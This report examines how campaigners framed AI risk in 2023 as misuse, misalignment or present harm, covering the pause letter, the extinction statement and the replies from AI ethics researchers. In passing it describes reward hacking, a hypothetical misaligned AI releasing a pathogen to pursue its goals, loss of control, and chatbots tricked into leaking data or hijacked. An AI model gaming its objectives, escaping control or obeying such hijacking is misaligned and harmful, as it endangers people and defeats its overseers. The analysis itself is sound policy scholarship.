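# Misuse, Misalignment and Present Harm: How Framing Divided and United AI Campaigners in 2023, and What Became Law

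## What did misuse, misalignment and present harm mean in the AI debate of 2023?

In 2023 researchers, company executives and campaigners often warned the public that artificial intelligence was dangerous, but they had different dangers in mind. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months (the pause letter). In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (the extinction statement). Several well-known researchers in AI ethics rejected both because they thought the harm most in need of laws was already happening.

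People in the 2023 debate described the danger of AI in three ways. In the misuse framing, people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example with weapons, cyberattacks or propaganda. In the misalignment framing, an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and in the worst case humans lose control of it. Governments usually call this "loss of control". In the present-harms framing, the companies and institutions that build and deploy AI are already causing harm through discrimination, exploited labour and surveillance. In this report, "AI safety advocates" are people who worry mainly about catastrophe, whether from misuse or misalignment, and "AI ethics critics" are people who use the present-harms framing and publicly opposed the pause letter, the extinction statement or both.

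### What a framing does

The term "framing" comes from the study of news and politics. The communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...". A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. American news in the cold war did all four when it presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement, and support for the other side as the remedy. A text need not do all four, and Entman held that what it omits may guide an audience as much as what it includes. The extinction statement, for example, names an outcome and a priority but gives no cause.

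Entman illustrates framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 per cent preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 people to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 22 per cent chose the first programme, under which 400 people would certainly die. The analogy with AI is imperfect because Kahneman and Tversky changed only the wording, whereas someone who talks about discrimination instead of rogue machines may well believe that rogue machines are impossible. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced any reader.

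Sociologists call a public struggle over how to describe an issue a "framing contest". In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and found that people use frames, among other things, to assign responsibility for what AI does to society. Misuse, misalignment and present harm differ most in how they assign that responsibility.

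### One attack, described three ways

Suppose a few people with little scientific training ask a chatbot how to grow and release a dangerous pathogen. The company that made the chatbot had trained it to refuse such requests, but it helps them, and people die. In the table, these facts stay the same and Entman's four elements change.

| | Misuse | Misalignment | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Amateurs can now do what once took a trained laboratory | A system did what its makers had tried to prevent | A company sold an unsafe product and the public bore the cost |
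| Cause | Ill intent and easy access to a capable model | Training that failed to instil the intended aims | Commercial haste, undocumented training data, no outside audit |
| Judgement | The attackers are guilty | Nobody wished it, but the developers built something they did not understand | The company is guilty, and so are officials who let it sell |
| Remedy | Vetting users, withholding hazardous research, prosecution | Research on control, tests before release, a halt to stronger systems | Legal liability, open records of training data, independent audits |

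The developer's role depends on the framing. When the concern is misuse, the developer is the government's natural partner in keeping a weapon from criminals, but when the concern is present harm, the developer is accused of causing it.

The example fits best under misuse. Biological attack is part of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), the standard official list of catastrophic misuse. Someone worried about misalignment would more likely leave out the terrorists and have the AI system arrange the release itself, to pursue a goal that people were obstructing. An AI ethics critic might refuse the example and talk instead about a hiring algorithm that turned down an applicant last week. That refusal is also a form of framing, because it changes which event counts as the problem.

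### Why misuse and misalignment share a name

Stephen Hawking distinguished misuse from misalignment when he said, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a survey of the British press, dates the remark to 2017. Misuse requires malice, but a misaligned system can do harm just by being very good at reaching a goal that differs from ours.

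Misuse and misalignment both still usually count as "AI safety", partly because the same institutions took them up. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 experts, had contributors from OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which were also centres of concern about superhuman machines. The engineering also overlaps. A chatbot that refuses to help a terrorist prevents misuse, but it will refuse only if its training was successful in giving it the behaviour its makers wanted, which is an alignment problem.

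The field has no agreed boundary, though. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simple view that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems is AI safety research, and argue that it fits badly with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk. That view would include an audit of a biased hiring tool, which people mostly did not call safety research in 2023. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object that reserving the word "safety" for extinction risk implies that biased policing is not a safety issue for the people it affects.

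Present harm differs from misuse because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru had co-written a paper showing that facial recognition identifies women and people of colour less accurately, so a police officer who uses such a system as instructed can still discriminate. In another case, recounted in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), Facebook's software mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and he was then arrested. Nobody at Facebook meant to harm him. The distinction is less clear for surveillance, where officials do intend to watch people, but often do so lawfully and with a product that works as advertised.

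Before 2023, analysts often divided AI risks differently, into misuse and accident, meaning harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added structural risk. They complained that the older pair focuses attention on the last step in a causal chain, a malicious user or a careless engineer. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

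The idea of misalignment grew out of accident risk, but it concerns systems far more capable than a self-driving car. Present harm overlaps with structural risk, the category in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe put lost jobs, lost privacy and monopoly. But a structural analyst expects the danger to remain much the same after any one actor reforms, while AI ethics critics blame particular companies for what they chose to build.

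### Two research communities

Worry about machines escaping control is older than either community. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that "the dominance of the machine" was drawing nearer, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), trace the modern safety tradition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned such fears into engineering problems, including "reward hacking", in which a system games the measure of success its designers gave it. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, strongly influenced the field and made preventing extinction a moral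 priority. The press was slow to take these concerns seriously, and when the Cambridge centre opened in 2012, some tabloids called its subject Terminator studies.

AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers find a social system that encodes old inequities and scales them up, and ask whose values the objective represents.

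The best-known statement of that outlook before ChatGPT was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a conference paper in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked how big language models should get. These programs learn from huge bodies of text to predict the next word. The paper cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Bender and her colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or Sudan to suffer the environmental harm from English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. They argued that text collected from the internet over-represents dominant views, and that the collections had grown too large for anyone to document. They also said that the models manipulate the form of language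 without understanding it, while human readers supply the meaning, so high benchmark scores mislead researchers and draw effort away from better approaches. They foresaw some deliberate abuse, such as generated misinformation, but most of the harms they described do not require a malicious user, and none requires a machine with its own aims.

Gebru was then co-lead of Google's ethical AI team. On 2 December 2020 she announced that the company had forced her out after a conflict over a draft of the paper. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told colleagues that the draft did not meet the company's standard for publication, and that Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday and lost access to her email before she got back. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021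 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell. Fortune (2021) reported that Google said Mitchell had removed confidential documents and other employees' private data, and that it still insisted Gebru had resigned.

Bristow and colleagues describe a grievance among ethics researchers that some of them had suffered professionally for raising algorithmic harms, often at companies that later supported the safety side's concerns with money, or at least in public statements. That history mattered in 2023, when the head of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement.

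The two communities mostly write papers separately. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their keywords and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed on one side. The figure measures working habits and vocabulary, and is a poor guide to what people believe. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had a record that mixed the two vocabularies, which is hard to reconcile with the "schism" described in the paper's abstract. Many participants reject the division into two camps altogether.

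### Peace proposals before 2023

The criticism that talk of superintelligence distracts from real problems predates the pause letter. Baum (2016) quoted it from Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". He proposed a different division, between people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society, which could put presentists and futurists on the same side.

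Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the perceived disconnect between the two sets of concerns a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could shape what happens with much more powerful systems, so people worried about the distant future had reason to care about that work. People working on privacy or bias could in turn use forecasting done by those focused on the long term.

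A year later Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, took the distinction itself apart. People who said "near-term" or "long-term", they showed, were running together four separate choices:

- whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones;
- whether to study immediate effects or distant ones;
- whether to stay with well-understood problems or accept speculative ones;
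- whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to the extreme.

Some questions get overlooked when people treat how soon an AI system will arrive and how long its effects will last as the same issue. For example, today's algorithms might entrench inequality for generations, which is a long-term effect of a near-term system. Confusing the two also produced false disagreements. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts doubted that superhuman AI would come soon, although Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon.

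Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, went furthest towards a practical plan. They proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement in which people back the same measure for different reasons and leave the reasons unsettled. It suits cases where a dispute looks intractable and action is urgent. As a precedent, they cited the scientists who united against anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s and helped to prepare the 1972 treaty. As a warning, they cited nanotechnology experts, who quarrelled in public in 2003 and, in their view, missed a chance to engage politicians. AI researchers who quarrelled in the same way might "poison the well" and lead policymakers to treat them as interest groups. Stix and Maas acknowledged that such agreements can break without notice when circumstances change, and can cut short a debate that might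 have led both sides to a better policy. A sloppy agreement may also settle on principles too vague to act on.

Their list of promising subjects opens with norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse. One side might worry about abuse of vulnerable people or new kinds of crime and the other about the open development of advanced systems, but both could support the same precautions. The list also includes disinformation and military AI.

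None of these proposals deals directly with blame. They treat the quarrel as one about time, evidence and priorities, and none of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four choices concerns who causes the harm. Someone who blames the AI companies may not be reconciled by hearing that present and future risks are connected. Baum, Prunkl and Maas also worked at institutes devoted to catastrophic or existential risk, so the proposals came largely from one side of the quarrel.

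### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, the model that the pause letter takes as its threshold.
- 22 March 2023: the date on the pause letter. Newspapers take it up about a week later.
- 31 March 2023: the authors of *Stochastic Parrots* publish a reply to it.
- 1 May 2023: news breaks that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has left Google and is warning about the technology.
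- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testifies before a US Senate subcommittee.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- 7 June 2023: the British government announces that it will host a summit on AI safety.
- 14 June 2023: the European Parliament adopts its negotiating position on the EU's AI Act.
- 21 July 2023: seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
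- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the European Union endorse a joint declaration.

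## How did the pause letter describe the danger, and why did people sign it?

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) opens by asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It then gives reasons that draw on all three framings. Its most vivid sentences are about misalignment, and many of its policy requests address present harm, but it hardly mentions misuse.

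### The warning

The institute's first complaint was that AI laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". This complaint covers both a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because the companies cannot stop racing each other, and misalignment, because they cannot control what they build.

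The institute then asked four questions. The first two were whether people should let machines fill their sources of information with "propaganda and untruth", and whether they should automate every job, even the satisfying ones. The other two were whether to build nonhuman minds that could one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization". The institute added that society must not leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

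The questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control belong to misalignment. The questions about propaganda and jobs are harder to place. Propaganda is usually misuse, but the letter describes machines spreading it and doesn't mention a human propagandist. An employer who replaces staff with software is using a lawful product as intended, so the question about jobs is closest to present harm, although the institute was writing about the future. The remark about tech leaders also fits present harm, because it blames the people who run the companies.

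The letter does not mention terrorists, pathogens, cyberattacks or weapons of any kind, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The closest it comes is a footnote on technologies that society has restrained before, which lists gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) alongside human cloning and eugenics.

Journalists tended to quote the letter's lines about control. A WIRED report of 29 March 2023, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, carried the phrase "out-of-control race" under its headline. Six months later, The Guardian (2023) quoted the same phrase and the questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control, but not those about propaganda and jobs. VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* omitted only the question about propaganda. Three articles are too few to show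 how the press as a whole covered the letter, and WIRED's own summary put jobs and misinformation first and called the replacement of humans a "distant prospect".

"Control" could also mean different things, so readers who distrusted Microsoft and readers who feared superintelligence could both agree that people were losing it. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is the institute's president, told a press conference that in the worst case humans would gradually lose control of civilisation. According to VICE, he said the current risk was that "we lose control to a bunch of unelected people in tech companies". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and the letter's first-listed signatory, talked at the same event about concentrated power and the danger to democracy.

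The footnotes are just as mixed. The institute listed twelve works, alphabetically by author, to support its claim that "extensive research" showed profound risks. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came second, just after *Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors soon objected that they had warned about different risks.

### The requests

The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute cited OpenAI's recent statement that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced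 projects might need to agree on limits to the growth of computing power. The institute agreed, and wrote "That point is now" to argue that these measures were already needed.

A list of policies for governments followed. The labels below go by what each measure would ordinarily do.

| Request | Closest framing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on training above GPT-4 | Misalignment | Delays future systems and leaves current products in use |
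| Tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | Misalignment, some misuse | Shows governments who could train a dangerous system |
| Watermarking and records of origin | Misuse | Helps people to spot fakes and owners to trace leaked models |
| New regulators; audits and certification | All three | Depends on what the regulators and auditors look for |
| Liability for harm caused by AI | Present harm | Makes companies pay |
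| Public money for technical safety research | Misalignment | Pays for work on controlling AI systems |
| Institutions for economic and political disruption | Present harm | Helps society to cope with lost jobs and threats to democracy |

The same measure can address more than one fear about AI. In an interview with Semafor's technology editor, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark defended liability for AI companies. He conceded that a lawsuit would come too late after an extinction, but expected many smaller disasters first. He argued that holding companies liable for those would create a culture of safety and slow the companies down.

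The pause itself addresses a much narrower range of dangers. Stopping training while leaving existing models alone makes sense if the danger lies in the next, more powerful model, but it does not address danger from what companies are already selling.

The letter was also vague. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* pointed out that the Future of Life Institute had not suggested how anyone could verify a halt. An early draft of the letter wrongly stated that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, which a company spokesperson denied. On 31 March, the institute tried to define "more powerful than GPT-4" in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wrote that most researchers accept total training computation as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. In response to the worry that other countries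 would catch up, it said six months was too short for that.

### Second thoughts about emphasis

Within days, the institute had to explain its position in an FAQ. It said that discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, damage to workers and environmental damage were "deeply concerning", and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against them. The FAQ also put more emphasis on misuse than the letter had. For readers who thought human-level AI was hype, it pointed out that malicious actors could already do harm with existing systems, and cited researchers who had shown in 2022 that a model for finding medicines could be used to design biochemical weapons.

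The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for lawmakers published on 12 April, almost reverses the letter's emphasis. Its introduction begins with misinformation and discrimination, then moves to disrupted labour markets and corporate power, followed by cheap chemical, biological and cyber weapons for non-state groups. It turns only then to AI systems that might pursue goals with little regard for human rights, human safety or, "in the most harrowing scenarios, human existence". The institute may have changed the order in response to criticism of the letter, or it may have thought that lawmakers would find discrimination easier to act on.

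The seven recommendations expand the letter's list, and several of them would have suited an AI ethics critic:

- Independent auditors would have to certify powerful general-purpose systems before release, and also systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. The institute's example of an obvious risk is a credit-scoring system that discriminates against an ethnic group.
- Companies would need to complete a risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of specialised computing power. Suppliers would check who their customers were, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.
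- National AI agencies would keep records of incidents, such as the arrest of an innocent person because of facial recognition.
- Developers of general-purpose systems would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm even if nobody proved them careless.
- Developers would have to put a hidden mark in their models, so that they could act against people who distributed stolen copies. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked in early March.
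- Governments would spend much more on technical safety research. The institute estimated that only about 100 people worldwide worked on it full time, against nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022.
- New standards would help people to tell real content from synthetic, and chatbots would have to disclose that they were not human.

A government could adopt almost all of the institute's recommendations without a pause. The institute admitted that six months might be too short to carry them out, and argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while lawmakers worked.

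### Signatures, real and false

Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatures on the pause letter on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute's copy dated 5 May 2023 gives 27,565, and the counter on its web page stood at 31,810 in August 2026. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an interview study of signatories, reported more than 50,000 in less than two months but gave no source. That figure may include names the institute had not checked. VICE, apparently writing in the first week, reported more than 30,000 when the public list was far shorter.

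VICE reported that impostors had signed the letter as Sam Altman, Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Altman's name was especially misleading because he appeared to be asking his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, then the institute's vice-president, confirmed to journalist Brandon Gorrell that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake, and said the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. But Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Altman's name came back after the letter's official release, and that the rapper Ja Rule also seemed to have signed, with both names near the top. The institute then stopped displaying new signatures until its checks caught up. It partly blamed someone who had shared the letter on social media before the agreed release time.

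Some real signatories had doubts too. A day after signing, Ken Holstein, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, asked the institute to remove his name, as scientists began to argue about what to demand. Emad Mostaque, the head of the AI company Stability AI, told reporters it was time to "put commercial priorities to the side and take a pause", then tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, told WIRED he was not personally concerned about existential dangers, but wanted time to learn how people used and misused one model before companies raced to build another.

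None of these people had drafted the letter. According to the Future of Life Institute, its staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits, and everyone else first heard of it when asked to sign. A signature is therefore evidence that someone was willing to be publicly associated with the letter, but only weak evidence of how that person saw the danger.

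### What the early signatories told two students

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, computer science students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked signatories directly why they had signed. For a course in spring 2023, they emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT, 143 people in all. Of the 37 who responded (about 26 per cent), 21 spoke to them in person or remotely and the others replied in writing. Most of the dated conversations took place between 20 April and 8 May.

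Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted that it was the right step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that anyone who signed expected one. Struckman and Kupiec reported that a large majority did not share the apocalyptic view in parts of the letter. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

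Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter even though he "disagreed with almost every line". "Doomsday is not upon us," he said, and he declined to predict whether it was coming. He worried about phishing emails, algorithms that polarise people for profit, and workers who had already lost their jobs to automation. He signed because many technology leaders were saying in public, for the first time, that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Vardi was one of three respondents who raised the possibility of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, though they differed in how sure they were.

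Ricardo Baeza-Yates, research director at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI, thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong. But he signed because the famous names gave it a chance of public impact. One harm he had in mind was the recent suicide of a person in Belgium, possibly with encouragement from a chatbot.

James Koppel, a software researcher with a doctorate from MIT, was mainly worried about existential risk. He thought that nobody could safely develop a system more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1 per cent chance of eradicating humanity was reason enough not to try. He saw the letter as a way to "get as many people on board as possible with some common ground".

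Eliezer Yudkowsky had similar fears but refused to sign. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in Time magazine on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it". He respected the signatories and thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, but he also thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more. He and Koppel disagreed more about the purpose of a public letter than about the dangers of AI.

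The respondents whose views fell between Vardi's and Koppel's raised misuse, misalignment and present harm. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, feared misuse, such as criminals cloning a voice to fake a kidnapping or using a language model to help make toxic substances. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), described misalignment, in which designers ask a system for something other than what they want and cannot know in advance what it will do to satisfy them. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry that Kenyan content moderators had viewed traumatic material for low pay and without psychological support. Most interviewees mentioned lost jobs, while very few mentioned the environment.

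Every signatory in the study thought companies were developing AI too fast, and none would have left the matter entirely to the market. Some signed to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, others signed to push regulators, and nearly all wanted the public to pay attention.

This resembles the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas had recommended two years earlier, but it is looser, because many of these signatories did not even believe in the measure they were backing. They shared a wish to say publicly that AI development was moving too fast. That was enough to get them to sign, but it gave lawmakers little idea of what they would support next.

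The study also found that people signed the letter without sharing the fear in its most conspicuous lines, which were about machines beyond human control. This suggests that raising misalignment does not always drive campaigners apart. But Struckman and Kupiec spoke almost entirely to signatories, so they could not measure how many other people those lines had put off.

They also conceded an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". The institute had personally invited hundreds of the early signatories weeks before publication, and the tens of thousands who signed later may have had quite different motives. The deliberate search for MIT addresses skewed the sample further. The interviews also took place about a month after publication, when critics had attacked the letter and no laboratory had paused, which made it easier for respondents to say they had never expected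 a pause. However, the interviewees read and approved how the study represented them, so misquotation is unlikely to explain their disagreement with the letter.

For one item on the questionnaire, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that "unintentionally misaligned AI is a greater concern than maliciously applied AI".

### What the organisers claimed afterwards

No company paused, and in September 2023, as the six months ran out, Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. His "key goal" had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many were anxious and afraid of looking like Luddites. He told The Guardian that corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were caught in a "race to the bottom" in which no company could stop alone. He considered the letter a success, saying it had made alarm about AI socially acceptable,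 and pointed to hearings in the US Senate and the coming British summit.

In March, however, the institute had written in the FAQ that its "central hope" was for the companies racing each other to pause and coordinate. Tegmark may have hoped for a pause without expecting one, and the interviews from April and May show that other signatories were sceptical well before the deadline. Even so, "starting a conversation" is a convenient goal to name once the main request has failed, because almost any reaction meets it.

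The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It noted that the EU had since strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. But these events also followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and European lawmakers had been working on their act since before the chatbot boom, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher who had signed it, saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", and no new laws.

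The statements the institute collected from prominent signatories for that anniversary varied as much as the students' interviews. The historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AI to an approaching fleet of intelligent aliens and warned that humans might lose control of the planet. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak wanted rules that would stop "horrible people" from doing evil with AI and hold human beings responsible.

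By the letter's first anniversary, the institute sounded more like Wozniak. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) wrote that the companies had if anything sped up, and he still called the most powerful systems uncontrollable. But the risks he named were misinformation and impersonation, mass unemployment, terrorists with biological and chemical weapons, and extreme power for a few unelected people. His list added terrorists, whom the letter had not mentioned, and left out the letter's warning about nonhuman minds that might replace us.

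## Why did AI ethics researchers reject both texts?

*Stochastic Parrots* is listed first among the research in the pause letter's footnotes, but its authors rejected the letter within days. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied on 31 March 2023 in the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google.

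The Future of Life Institute had cited a paper by Bender and her colleagues to support its opening claim, that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks". Max Tegmark defended the citation in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that citing people only meant claiming that "they're endorsing that sentence". But Bender and her colleagues could not endorse it, because their paper had denied that language models understand anything, and so they saw "human-competitive intelligence" as marketing.

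Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, had a similar complaint. The institute had cited a 2022 paper in which she and a co-author argued that AI could already affect decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other threats to human existence. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. She took existential risk seriously but objected to tying it to superhuman machines, so her position fit neither camp's usual description.

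### The statement of 31 March

The two sides were closer on policy than their tone suggests. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four researchers agreed with "a number of recommendations in the letter", such as watermarking and records of provenance, and said they had proposed them in their own paper two years earlier. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and turned the discussion towards the risks of imaginary minds.

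Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, quoted the ethics researchers' alternative at length. They wanted regulation that would require companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them accountable for what their products produce. They did not ask for a pause. The harms they named were exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media that reinforces existing power structures, and the concentration of power. They argued that the race to build bigger models was a series of business decisions made for profit, which regulation could change, and "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run".

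Their objection to the framing is best read as one about priorities. A watermarking law would work the same way whatever its sponsors believed about digital minds, so the letter's opening did not weaken that proposal. However, legislators who accepted the opening would probably start with the next, more powerful model, while those who accepted the statement would start with the data, contractors and customers of the models already on sale.

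### Three risks and their present-day counterparts

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had replied to the letter two days earlier in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, safety and the effect on work were three of the main risks of AI, but argued that in each case the institute had chosen a speculative version of the problem and ignored the one already hurting people.

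| Subject in the pause letter | Version they called speculative | Version they called real |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Malicious people flood the internet with machine-made disinformation | People trust plausible errors. The news site CNET drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 |
| Jobs | AI makes all work obsolete | Power shifts from workers to companies. Image generators use artists' work without paying, and workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT earned under $2 an hour |
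| Nonhuman minds and loss of control | AI takes over or destroys civilisation | Users trick chatbots into leaking confidential details, and attackers could hijack assistants connected to personal data and other systems |

A pause would not help anyone in the right-hand column. Kapoor and Narayanan suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts as one way to treat artists fairly, and said "feel-good interventions" distracted from such difficult debates.

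They also thought containment suited nuclear weapons and human cloning much better than language models, which were far cheaper to build and getting cheaper. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA took up four gigabytes and ran on a 2020 MacBook. They wanted governments to use product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a search engine and a medical adviser.

The first two pairs in the table work well, but the third is weaker. Its two problems, a chatbot that leaks data and a machine that escapes control, mainly have the word "safety" in common. The first is not an early form of the second, and solving one would not do much for the other. Kapoor and Narayanan were also forecasting in that row. They described hacked assistants shutting down systems and worms spreading through language models, which might happen once companies connected chatbots to other software. Their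 real harms were nearer and better understood than the institute's, but not all of them had happened.

### Who answers for the harm

Both replies rest on a complaint about responsibility. Bender agreed on Twitter that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race, but wrote that nobody had built a "digital mind" or was building one, according to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. The joint statement added that such language deceives people into believing in "a sentient being behind the synthetic media". People who think a machine has a mind may also treat it as the one that acts, and forget the company that chose its training data and put it on sale.

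That criticism is only partly fair to the pause letter. In its most quoted questions, machines flood information channels and outsmart and replace people. But the institute addressed its demand to the laboratories, complained of "unelected tech leaders" and asked for liability for harm caused by AI. In the letter, companies are developers who have lost control of a race, while the critics saw them as employers and sellers who were exploiting people.

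The charge fits the extinction statement better, because the Center for AI Safety's single sentence named nobody. On the day the statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, called the phrase "risks from AI" ambiguous and said it implied "an autonomous rogue agent". They asked about the people who would use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously.

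This argument about responsibility does not depend on Bender's doubts about what AI can do. Even if the critics had badly underestimated the technology, a company that trains a system it cannot control would still be responsible for the result. The Future of Life Institute took that view in April 2023, when it asked for strict liability.

### Why misuse was no better

Focusing on criminal misuse instead of rogue AI would not have satisfied these critics, because it shifts the blame from the software to its users and still leaves out the companies that make it.

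Kapoor and Narayanan argued that disinformation is easy to write but hard to get people to see. They had seen no prominent disinformation campaign that used open models, although models good enough to write the material had been available for some time. They also argued that the fear of malicious users gave companies "the perfect justification for keeping their models locked down". OpenAI had cited this fear as one of its reasons for disclosing so little about GPT-4.

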